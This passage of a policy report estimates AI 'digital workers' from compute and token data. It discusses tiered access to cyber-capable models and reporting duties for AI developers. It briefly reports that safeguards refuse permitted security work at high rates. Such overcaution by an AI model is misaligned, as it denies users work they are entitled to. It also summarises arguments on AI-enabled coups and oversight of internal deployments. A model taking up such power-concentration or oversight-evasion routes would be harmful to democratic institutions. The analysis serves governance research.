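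*F* is the number of H100e multiplied by the H100's peak rate, the utilization and the 86,400 seconds in a day. Suppose an agency rents 1,000 H100s, achieves 10% of their peak 8-bit rate, and runs a model with 100 billion active weights. The chips perform 1.7 × 10²² operations a day, enough for 86 billion tokens at 200 billion operations per token. The agency has 43,000 digital workers if a day's work takes 2 million tokens, or 11,000 if it takes 8 million.

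The holder can measure *F* and look up *c* or get it from the model's developer. *t* is much harder to determine because it depends on the task and on how the model approaches it.

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in October 2025

Epoch AI inferred from reporting by The Information that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 800,000 to 1.4 million. The 44% used for inference was about 480,000 H100e. At their peak 8-bit rate, these could perform 8.2 × 10²⁵ operations a day. A utilization of 5% to 30% reduces that to between 4 × 10²⁴ and 2.5 × 10²⁵, and Epoch AI used a central figure of about 10²⁵.

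If GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token, 10²⁵ operations a day produce roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens, which Epoch AI rounds to 10 to 100 trillion. The usage-based estimate of 20 trillion also depends on uncertain inputs. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier, and Epoch AI extrapolated that growth by three months to get 4 billion. Halving the assumed message length would halve the estimate.

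Epoch AI combined the two estimates into one with a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day, so 19 trillion is at least plausible for OpenAI.

Epoch AI then tried two ways of setting *t*. The first uses the speed of human thought, which it puts at around 380 words per minute, or 182,000 words (about 240,000 tokens) in eight hours. This method assumes that a GPT-5 token accomplishes as much as a token's worth of human thinking. The second uses METR's software tasks. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work on these tasks, so an eight-hour day would take 800,000 to 8 million.

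| Basis for a working day | Tokens per working day | Digital workers from 19 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |

The combined median is 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing 19 trillion by 7 million gives 2.7 million tokens per working day, which is 11 times the thinking-speed figure and well inside the METR range. The median therefore depends mostly on METR's tasks. These tasks are the better basis because their token counts come from a model doing actual work, but they cover only software. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than one would estimate from a human translator's thinking time, so the same chips would be equivalent to many more translators than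 programmers.

Even if OpenAI had told a regulator its exact token count, the choice of *t* would still have left a range of 2.4 to 80 million workers. To narrow that range, the regulator would need to know how many tokens the company's models use per completed task and how long people take to do the same tasks. The estimate also goes out of date quickly. With the same model and the same share of chips on inference, the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI had by the end of 2025 would give about 11 million digital workers.

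### Input, output and cached tokens

The formula works only if the daily total and *t* count the same tokens. Chips perform roughly as many operations for each token they read as for each token they write, so a total calculated from hardware includes both. But Epoch AI's METR-based figure seems to count only output, because Epoch AI prices the tokens at GPT-5's output rate. In its later model of ordinary requests, the input is eight times as long as the output. If that ratio held for all 19 trillion tokens, only about 2.1 trillion would be output, and the METR-based range would fall from 2.4–24 million workers to 260,000–2.6 million.

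Agents use even more input tokens for each output token. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed cites results from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, in which agents used an average of about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens per eight-hour run. A supply of 19 trillion tokens a day would cover 38 million such runs if only output counted, and 640,000 if input counted too.

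The same ambiguity affects figures from companies. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that Meta's 85,000 employees had used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 2 trillion a day. At 0.8 to 8 million tokens per digital worker per working day, that would equal 250,000 to 2.5 million digital workers. But the 60 trillion includes input. If the input was 25 times as long as the output, as Epoch AI assumes for this case, the output alone would equal 10,000 to 96,000 digital workers.

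Much of what agents read is text they have already processed. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* gives figures from OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests to many models. In August 2026, agents on the platform accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, which are earlier text whose intermediate results the system has kept in memory. Less than 1.1 trillion of the agents' tokens were therefore new.

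Cached tokens take far less computation to process than new ones, though they still use memory. A developer whose agents started rereading longer histories could report several times as many tokens without getting any more done. Reports should therefore list output, new input and cached input separately.

### Estimates from the brain and from prices

Some earlier estimates of digital workers divided a stock of computing power by the computing power of a human brain instead of using tokens. Epoch AI assumes a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day, so OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would be enough for about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and calls it "around 500×" smaller than its own estimate. But the estimate in its post is 7 million, which is 60 times 116,000, or 70 times 100,000. A 500-fold gap would require an estimate of about 50 million.

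Even the corrected ratio overstates the difference. A simulated brain that ran all day could work three eight-hour shifts, but Epoch AI's digital worker does only one. Measured in working days, the brain method gives about 350,000, a twentieth of 7 million and just below the lower end of Epoch AI's interval.

The brain method has worse problems. The brain's computing power is very uncertain, and a value of 10¹⁴ would make the result ten times as large. The estimate also doesn't depend on which model the chips are running. If a company switched to a model that did the same work with a tenth of the operations, its real capacity would rise tenfold, but the estimate wouldn't change.

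An analyst can also estimate the number of workers from prices, as caseymilkweed does. In METR's tests, about $80 of model use matched 13 hours of human labour, which is roughly $6 per hour of labour. Amazon charged about twice that for an hour on an H100, so half an H100-hour was worth one hour of expert work. At the end of 2024, the world had about 4 million H100e of Nvidia chips, enough to do the work of 8 million people at any moment.

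At the same rate, OpenAI's 480,000 H100e would supply 23 million hours of work a day, or 2.9 million digital workers. This is close to Epoch AI's median, but both calculations rely on METR's tasks, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. The result also depends on the rental price. If an H100 cost $3 an hour instead of about $12, the same $6 would pay for two H100-hours, and the estimate would drop to about 720,000 workers.

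### Estimating concurrent agents from memory

In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), which estimates how many agents could run at once on all the chips that manufacturers worldwide can build from 2025 through 2027. Li and Bye count an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

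Their starting point is high-bandwidth memory, because its supply limits how many AI chips the industry can make. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90% of the world's supply by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Expected memory shipments therefore give a limit on future chips, even before anyone knows exactly which ones the companies will build. The calculation is

agents = (memory shipped / memory per GB300) × agents per GB300

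A GB300 has about 288 gigabytes. If manufacturers shipped 5.8 billion gigabytes, for example, that would be enough for about 20 million GB300s. With five agents on each, the total would be 100 million. (These are invented numbers to show the method.)

Epoch AI estimates on its *Economic impact of AI* page that 33 to 171 million agents could run concurrently using the most capable models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, or 11 to 58 times as many. The estimate for the most capable models varies only about fivefold.

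Li and Bye also convert these agents to full-time employees by hours worked. An agent that never stops runs 168 hours a week and an employee works about 40, so each agent counts as 4.2 employees. That gives 140 million to 700 million employees for the most capable models and 8 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The conversion doesn't account for how much an agent or an employee gets done in an hour.

All these figures are upper limits. They count chips that manufacturers could build, but delays in constructing data centres could leave some of those chips idle. They also assume that every chip runs agents and none are used for training. For their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers, which would support about 7 to 34 million agents.

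There may not be enough paying work even for those. At current prices, that 20% would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. One reader pointed out in the comments that current prices are a doubtful basis for this forecast. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling by 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

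### How many agents a chip can serve

The number of agents per chip depends on how fast the chip can produce tokens. Epoch AI published a model of this speed in May 2026 for Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s. The rack has to perform the calculations and move Kimi K2.6's weights and stored results from memory to the processors. It can do both at once, so the total time is about the time the slower task takes.

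For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the time to finish a batch of *B* requests is

time = max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*) milliseconds

The first term is calculation time, which is about 1 millisecond per request to read the input and 0.5 milliseconds to write the output. The second term is the time spent moving data. The rack has to fetch all 500 gigabytes of weights for every step of writing, which takes 0.87 milliseconds at 576 terabytes per second, or about 869 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens. Each request adds another 0.5 milliseconds to fetch its own stored results.

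With 100 requests, the calculations take 150 milliseconds and moving the data takes 919. The processors are idle most of the time, and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens per second. With 869 requests, the calculations and the data movement each take about 1.3 seconds, and output reaches 667,000 tokens per second. Beyond that point, calculation limits output, so extra requests don't increase the total. They only reduce each user's share, which falls from 767 tokens per second with 869 requests to 333 with 2,000.

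The formula relies on chunked prefill, in which the processors handle new input while they would otherwise wait for memory. The full model also includes speculative decoding, in which a small language model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together. Where memory is the limit, this can multiply total output by 1.6 to 2.

Real systems are slower than the performance model predicts. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 tests of Kimi K2.5, an AI model nearly identical to the one it had modeled, and found that the uncorrected version overestimated output fivefold on average. The predictions fit the tests best with chips running at 65% of their peak rate for calculation and 30% for moving data, and with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections reduced the estimate for a full rack from over 600,000 tokens per second to 400,000. The tests with the highest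 output used systems substantially smaller than a full rack, so the corrected figure is still an extrapolation.

Epoch AI assumes that users need at least 35 tokens per second. Dividing its worldwide totals for tokens per second by 35 implies that all of Nvidia's GB200s and GB300s could have run about 570 million agents at the end of 2025 with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 14 million with 128,000. The second figure is probably too low because Epoch AI assumes that the chips read every input from scratch, whereas real agents can reuse most of it from the cache. Still, a developer that reports how many agents it can run should also report how much text they typically work with.

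### More copies or faster copies

A developer can use the same chips to run many slow agents or fewer fast ones. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) calculated this trade-off for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Dean imagined 1,000 future inference chips running a model with 10 trillion weights. If each chip held one copy of the weights, shared by 440 agents, the chips could run 440,000 agents at 45 tokens per second each. If each copy were spread over ten chips and shared by ten agents, they could run 1,000 agents at 1,350 tokens per second each.

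The fast agents are 30 times as quick, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls by a factor of 15. A developer might accept this for urgent work or for a problem whose steps must be done in order. With the same inventory, it would report 1,000 agents if it ran the fast ones and 440,000 if it ran the slower ones.

Dean forecast that by the end of 2027 the leading AI company would use 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers. The forecast's summary gives about 1 million copies at 50 times the speed of human thought, or 500 words per second. Its detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second for the same period. Since 500 words is roughly 660 tokens, the summary implies about 2.6 times as much total output as the table.

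Based on the table's figures, the copies would write 22 trillion tokens a day, only slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of OpenAI in 2025. Dean assumed the copies would be vastly better researchers than any human, so these similar totals represent very different amounts of useful capacity.

Dean's hardware forecast has done well so far. It predicted that the leading company would use an average of 1 million H100e during 2025, and Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI rose from 386,000 to 1.74 million over that year. The predicted number of copies depends on much more speculative assumptions, including a custom chip that AI helps to design, so an overseer shouldn't treat this 2025 forecast as a measurement of what any company can run.

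### From running agents to finished work

The estimates above are hard to compare because they cover different hardware and count different things.

| Source | Hardware | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, tokens | OpenAI's inference chips, autumn 2025 | Human working days supplied each day | 7 million (400,000 to about 300 million) |
| Epoch AI, brain | The same chips | Brains running all day | About 116,000 |
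| caseymilkweed | The world's Nvidia chips, end of 2024 | Hours of expert work per hour | 8 million |
| Li and Bye | Chips shipped worldwide, 2025 to 2027 | Agents running at once | 33 to 171 million |
| Dean (forecast) | 6% of one company's computing power, end of 2027 | Agents running at once | 600,000 at 430 tokens per second |

To get from agents running at once to completed work, an overseer needs at least three more facts:

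working days completed = agents × hours run per day × speed × success rate / 8

Speed means how many hours of human work an agent does in an hour. Suppose a developer has 1 million agents that each run 12 hours a day and work three times as fast as a person, and 60% of their work is correct. Each day, they complete the equivalent of 21.6 million hours of correct human work, or 2.7 million eight-hour working days.

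How much faster agents are than people varies greatly by task. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post, estimates that 6.8 million digital employees could produce as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people. The same agents would be no faster than people, and perhaps slower, at operating ordinary desktop software. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 72.7% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, about the same as humans at 72.4%, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people for the same task. The estimate for code and documents is one blogger's and gives little information about quality. Still, an agency that mainly fills in forms on old software shouldn't use a multiplier that comes from programming.

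Overseers could use a standard test to measure how fast agents produce tokens. According to NVIDIA, AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, counts how many agents a system can support at a set minimum speed. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* counts only periods when all the agents have been active for at least 30 seconds, so a brief peak doesn't inflate the result. It also reports output per chip, per megawatt and per dollar of rental. A developer could run such a test on its own systems and report the number of agents along with the speed. However, the benchmark's total throughput includes cached input, so it shouldn't go into the digital-worker formula unchanged.

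Hours are usually easier to establish, since a developer should have logs of when each agent was active. An agent that spends half its session waiting for a program to finish or a person to answer a question still counts as one running agent, but it does less work than one that works throughout.

The success rate affects the number of tokens needed as well as the quality of the work. If each attempt at a task takes 500,000 tokens and half of the attempts fail, each success takes 1 million tokens on average. This halves the number of digital workers unless *t* already includes failed attempts. Someone also has to check the work for failures. None of the six models in Epoch AI's November 2026 test met Epoch's standard for employees' work, so an organization with similar standards would have to check nearly everything.

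The time needed to check agents' work can easily limit how much of it is usable. In the example above, the agents attempt 36 million hours of work a day. If a person needs six minutes to check each hour's worth, the developer needs 450,000 full-time reviewers. With only 10,000, it could check enough to get 60,000 working days of correct output, about 2% of what the formula gives. The developer could skip the checks, but then 40% of the work it used would be wrong. A report on agents should therefore include how many people review their output and how much of it goes out unreviewed.

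### The objection to worker-equivalents

A figure such as "7 million digital workers" can mislead anyone who sees only the headline, because "worker" suggests a replacement for an employee. Epoch AI makes that reading more likely by comparing its 7 million with the 2.1 million people employed by the world's largest employer. The title of Li and Bye's post puts the number of agents in the "hundreds of millions", although most of the range for the best models is below 100 million or not far above it. One reader commented that the post was "almost like a doomsday prediction for millions of workers". A single comment doesn't show how most people read the post, but a legislator with less time could easily draw the same conclusion.

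Epoch AI limits its figure to tasks that AI can already do, and says it would be wrong to conclude that 7 million people are about to lose their jobs. If a job consists of ten tasks and a model can do six of them, adding digital workers will not complete the other four. The figure could also understate economic impact, because AI systems may eventually do things that no person can.

The comparison an author chooses can affect the reader's impression more than the estimate itself, and analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from nearly identical numbers. caseymilkweed compares 8 million worker-equivalents with a billion knowledge workers and concludes that AI is still small. 01.me concludes that the output of 6.8 million is far from negligible. Epoch AI points out that 7 million is tiny next to the world's workforce but hundreds of times the roughly 10,000 people employed by the leading AI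 developers.

Worker-equivalents are still worth calculating. Very few legislators know what 19 trillion tokens a day means, and a figure in working days at least shows whether a developer's capacity resembles that of a small office or a large country. If the developer keeps the tasks and the value of *t* the same, the figure can also show how fast its capacity is growing. A range is enough for these purposes, and the report should state it before the median.

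For decisions about a particular service, an overseer would find a unit from that service more useful. A benefits agency, for example, could report that its AI budget pays for 40,000 draft letters a day, that staff have time to check 5,000, and that one in eight of those needs correction. Readers would not mistake these figures for a count of employees, and the agency could compare them with the number of letters it has to send.

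## From access rights to who can use how much

A benefits agency that drafts 40,000 letters a day with AI probably owns neither the chips nor the model. It has an account with a supplier, and the terms of that account limit what staff can do. An inventory entry such as "access to Claude" leaves out those terms.

The model version limits how good the work can be, and the safeguards rule out some kinds of work. Volume is how much the customer may run, which a supplier can limit by tokens, spending or number of users. Tools determine what the model can act on. A model that can run a company's software can test its own findings, while one in a chat window can only suggest what to test. The supplier may also reserve computing power for some customers. The others share the remaining chips and may have to wait when demand is high.

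### What Anthropic's access tiers specify

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised on 6 October 2026, has three tiers for security professionals. Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and confirming that a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorized penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Specialized Access extends to testing critical systems such as power grids and flight operating systems. All three tiers include the same models, but Anthropic loosens the safeguards further in the higher tiers.

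Defense Access has no default limit on users. Red Team Access allows up to 75 per organization and Specialized Access up to 25. These caps apply to people, and one person can run many agents, so 25 users with a large budget could get far more done than 75 with a small one.

Approval doesn't always lead to use. On most products, an administrator first has to assign the permission to particular staff roles or workspaces. In Anthropic's developer console, an organization that exceeds its user cap loses the special access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. A company with Specialized Access and 26 users would have no usable capacity at that tier, although its inventory would still correctly list the access.

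By default, approval also covers only an organization's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use the models for its customers, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let those customers prompt the models themselves.

### Two users of one model

Suppose a hospital and a bank both list "Claude Mythos 5.2" in their inventories. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives starting prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If scanning one program for flaws takes 10 million input tokens and 500,000 output tokens, each scan costs $100 ($80 for input and $20 for output). Apart from the prices and tier rules, the numbers in this example are invented.

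| | Hospital | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Safeguards | Defense Access: may confirm flaws | Red Team Access: may also write exploits |
| Monthly budget | $3,000, or 30 scans | $600,000, or 6,000 scans |
| Tools | Source code, read only | Source code, command line and a test copy of each system |
| Reserved computing power | None | Enough for 100 agents at once |
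| Staff who check results | 2 people, 20 scans a month | 75 people, 3,000 scans a month |
| Scans completed and checked | 20 a month | 3,000 a month |

The bank can complete 150 times as many scans, and its agents can try out each flaw on a test system. Staff numbers limit both organizations more than budget does. This is realistic, since Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck in cybersecurity, now that models find so many.

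The gap would widen in an emergency. If each scan takes two hours, the bank could use its reserved computing power to run 1,200 scans in a day and check the most urgent results first. The hospital would depend on the supplier's spare capacity and on what was left of its own monthly budget. Anthropic sells a faster mode of Mythos 5.2 at twice the price, but using it would halve the number of scans the hospital could afford.

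### Restricted releases in 2026

Anthropic introduced its first restricted Mythos model in April 2026, before it had the three tiers. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organizations also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and said it would later charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

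An outsider can estimate the token volume from those figures. If Anthropic valued the credits at the later price, and the partners used 20 input tokens for each output token, $100 million would buy about 3.4 trillion tokens. That is less than a fifth of what OpenAI handled in a single day in autumn 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. An equal split among 50 organizations would give each $2 million, enough for 6,400 scans of the size above, though the real split may have been very uneven. At Mythos 5.2's prices, $100 million would buy about three times as many tokens.

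In early June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. By then, the earlier partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

Ten days later, at 5:21 in the afternoon, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). In the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. An access entry should therefore name everyone who can withdraw the right and state how much notice they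 have to give.

Anthropic is now moving the Glasswing partners to Specialized Access, a tier in which it reviews each application together with the US government. The tier's published cap limits even a company as large as Microsoft to 25 approved users.

The stronger safeguards on Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, make little difference outside the restricted fields. Anthropic reports that Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research and Mythos scored 75.3%. For cybersecurity, its comparison gives only the Mythos scores, such as 89.6% on rediscovering known flaws, so readers can't tell how much ability Fable users lose. The older Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% on the same cybersecurity test without safeguards. The verification program loosens the safeguards on Opus too, so a verified team with Opus 5.5 may be better equipped for security work than an ordinary customer with Fable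 5.2.

OpenAI uses one name for both versions of GPT-6 Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the widely released version reviews code and patches flaws but will not write a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. A small group of testers got Astra's full cyber abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend advanced access afterwards through Daybreak Blue, its program for cyber defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers include the US government and some companies, but that OpenAI declined to name the organizations. Two agencies could therefore both truthfully list "GPT-6 Astra" even if only one could use it to build an exploit.

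Even approved users are sometimes refused work that their tier allows. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block permitted security work. An overseer could ask what share of permitted requests the safeguards blocked, since a customer whose model refuses a third of them can do considerably less than its token budget would otherwise allow.

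### Trusted partners under Executive Order 14409

Restricted releases give AI companies influence over who has the best defensive tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Executive Order 14409, the voluntary federal scheme for testing models' cyber abilities before release, also gives the government a part in these choices.

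Under the order, developers can work with the government to select "trusted partners", who get early access to models above the classified cyber threshold. The stated aims are secure innovation and stronger protection of critical infrastructure. Under another clause, the Department of Homeland Security must make such models available, where appropriate, to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order doesn't define "trusted partner" or set out how an organization qualifies.

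A policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI*, objects that the selection is internal to government agencies and has no published criteria. The selection isn't entirely internal, because the order also involves the developers. But without published criteria, a utility that wants access can't find out whether it qualifies or why officials chose a competitor. The memo warns that existing relationships could decide who gets access and shut out smaller infrastructure firms. It points to an earlier federal cybersecurity partnership, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, whose first members were mostly large cloud and security vendors. The partnership never published clear membership criteria, and a government advisory committee later recommended making the requirements more transparent.

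The memo proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for selecting partners after public comment. A partner would need a specific infrastructure role for the model and enough security to protect it. The public benefit would have to match the partner's commercial advantage, and the partner would have to log its use of the model. A business relationship with the developer wouldn't disqualify an applicant, but it couldn't be the reason for selection. The memo puts the initial cost at $2.5 million.

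The memo also objects that the National Security Agency both helps set the cyber threshold and decides which models cross it. The memo proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the testing while the agency keeps the final decision.

These criteria would make the selection fairer, but none of them concerns how much each partner can use. One partner could have the budget to run ten agents and another ten thousand. The logging requirement would at least create the records needed to compare their use, if the government asked partners for totals.

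### Exclusive access as a danger in itself

Restricting access to a model reduces misuse by outsiders, but it leaves the people who keep access with abilities nobody else has. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that this could allow a few people, or even one, to seize power in an established democracy. They mean AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, which they considered far beyond the systems of April 2025.

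Leaders have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse an order or warn others. With sufficiently advanced AI, a small group could hack into a military's autonomous systems, or develop weapons without engineers who might become whistleblowers. It could also use AI to plan propaganda and find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards.

The paper gives several reasons why access might become this concentrated. Only a few organizations develop the most capable models, and rising costs or a government takeover could reduce their number further. A developer whose AI speeds up its research could pull far ahead of its rivals. Its chief executive, or a senior official, could then demand exclusive use of the newest model, citing security or productivity.

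This forecast could fail at several points. For example, several companies might reach the same abilities at about the same time, which would reduce any one group's advantage. An overseer can still use the argument without accepting its estimate of the danger. It identifies facts that current reporting duties don't clearly cover, such as how many people can use a developer's best model and how much computing power each person controls.

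Under the proposal, developers would disclose what their models can do, including models that only their own staff use. They would also disclose who is using AI, for what, and with how much compute, along with their safeguards against coups, their own assessments of the risk, and their model specs (documents that describe how a model should behave). If full publication would endanger national security, enable misuse or expose trade secrets, the information should still go to a significant number of the developer's employees, officials in the executive, and legislators, with several legislators from every major party. Expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors should receive it too. The auditors would need enough access to confirm that the information is accurate and the redactions are justified.

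Their recommendations on access to the abilities themselves vary by field.

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing development and use |
| Cyber | First those who secure critical systems, especially at AI developers and in the military, then others |
| AI research | Employees from several teams, auditors, and evaluators such as AI safety institutes |
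| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public where possible; otherwise employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

Sharing a model isn't enough if one group keeps most of the computing power. Suppose a company's executives can run 100,000 agents and its auditors can run 50 of the same model. Both have access, but the executives can do 2,000 times as much work. One proposal for AI research is that no team or small group of executives should have much more powerful abilities than everyone else, whether through better models or more compute. Under this proposal, projects that use a lot of compute would need approval from more people.

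### Rules for a developer's own staff

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, recommends in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) that each company adopt a policy on who may use its highly advanced internal models and under what conditions. Staff members' level of access would depend on what their work requires and possibly on their security clearance. An Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would enforce the policy through technical monitoring and human review.

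Before using a model internally, the company would prepare a system card for cleared staff and relevant government agencies. The card would cover the model's abilities, test results and safety measures. A separate card makes sense because the internal version may have different safeguards, tools and permissions from the one customers use.

Access based on necessity can conflict with the recommendations in the coups report. A company might decide that only eight people need its strongest model. This would make theft and careless use less likely, but it would give those eight people the kind of exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. Stix and colleagues also list the undetected accumulation of power among their main concerns, so they would presumably not accept such an arrangement without outside scrutiny. A company could keep the number of users small and let a larger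 group see how much compute each one uses and for what.

### Legislative approval of government AI

The Institute for Law and AI has proposed requiring legislative approval for major government deployments of AI. To apply such a rule, legislators would have to decide what counts as major. The information they usually see, such as contract terms, numbers of use cases and training compute, gives little indication of how much an agency will use a model.

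A threshold based on access would work better. It could combine the number of agents or tokens per day, the actions those agents can take without a person's approval, and the safeguards the supplier has removed. For example, a legislature might allow a tax authority to run up to 2,000 agents for two years, directed by one named office. The agents could read returns and draft letters but not change records or send anything. The authority would need a new vote to run 20,000 agents or to let them issue penalties.

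Model upgrades are harder to handle. Developers now release new versions every few months, so voting on each one would be impractical. But an upgrade can turn an assistant that drafts letters into one that could decide cases. The legislature could require new test results with each upgrade and vote only on changes in scale, powers or safeguards.

Reports would also need to break down totals by the official in charge. Forethought recommends that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that armed forces buy such systems from several providers. If a legislature learned only that the army had 50,000 agents, it couldn't tell whether fifty commanders directed a thousand each or one commander directed them all.

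Legislative votes take time, and an agency under cyberattack may need a stronger model the same day. A workable law would probably have to permit emergency use for a short period. The permission would then lapse unless the legislature approved it.

### Secrecy, commerce and the spread of dangerous abilities

Developers and agencies have good reasons to keep access lists private. Attackers could use a list of organizations with access to the least restricted models to choose which accounts to steal, and competitors could use customer names, volumes and prices.

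De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but says officials shouldn't use classification to hide the existence, length or outcome of a review. In August 2026 she wrote that roughly 100 organizations had been approved for access and that nobody had published the criteria. She asks for yearly public statistics on the models reviewed and unclassified summaries for Congress. She compares this with export controls, where the government published hardware performance thresholds but kept its assessment methods secret.

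The Federation of American Scientists' memo likewise proposes publishing criteria, which wouldn't require a public list of names. A developer could also report the number of organizations, approved users and tokens in each tier. These totals would reveal little about a tier with hundreds of members, but they could identify a customer in a tier with one or two.

Sharing the abilities themselves is riskier. Each additional early user makes a leak more likely, as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for the general release of Mythos-level cyber abilities, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. A week later it announced Fable 5, a safeguarded version for wider use. The government issued its suspension order within days. Anthropic understood that officials believed they knew of a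 bypass method, presumably for the safeguards.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar agree that some abilities are too dangerous to make public, but they argue that several trusted organizations should have them instead of one, and that more than one party should monitor their use. This is most convincing for auditors and legislative staff who use a model on the developer's servers, because they never receive a copy of the weights and the developer can end their access. It is less convincing when hundreds of companies can use a model to write exploits, because one stolen account could do serious damage before anyone noticed. Keeping access narrow may also gain only limited time, since Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

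If a developer or government decides not to share certain abilities, the authors propose that trusted outsiders at least be able to monitor their use through saved logs and transcripts. A legislative committee could then see which officials had used an exploit-writing model, and how much, without being able to run it. Interpreting those logs would take technical staff, and the authors recommend that governments build that expertise in the legislature as well as the executive.

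## Reporting how far AI research is automated

AI developers use their own models to write research code, run experiments and monitor training. Proposals for reporting on this use are more detailed than those for any other use of AI models. The fullest is in a blueprint for a federal AI law that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, published in August 2026.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* lists the automation of AI research and development (R&D) as one of five areas of risk, and the only one with its own reporting programme. ARI gives three reasons. Faster AI research could speed up progress in every other dangerous field, such as hacking. People oversee less of the research as AI does more of it, so reporting is easier to set up early. Outsiders also can't determine whether automated research would accelerate uncontrollably or stall, because the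 evidence comes from internal systems that developers have reasons to keep private.

### Who would file, and when

The duty would apply to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. California uses the same compute threshold but reserves its stricter duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. A well-funded start-up with no product could therefore fall under ARI's rule but not California's stricter duties. ARI would have the regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually define covered models by what they can do.

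ARI bases its timetable on the reports that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would file every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how far their R&D is automated. The four-day filing would include any safety measures the change had triggered under the developer's own framework. ARI doesn't set a numerical threshold for "material". It wants the law to set four broad categories of disclosure and the regulator to write the measurement rules. The blueprint names only one of the four categories, which covers safety, evaluation and oversight.

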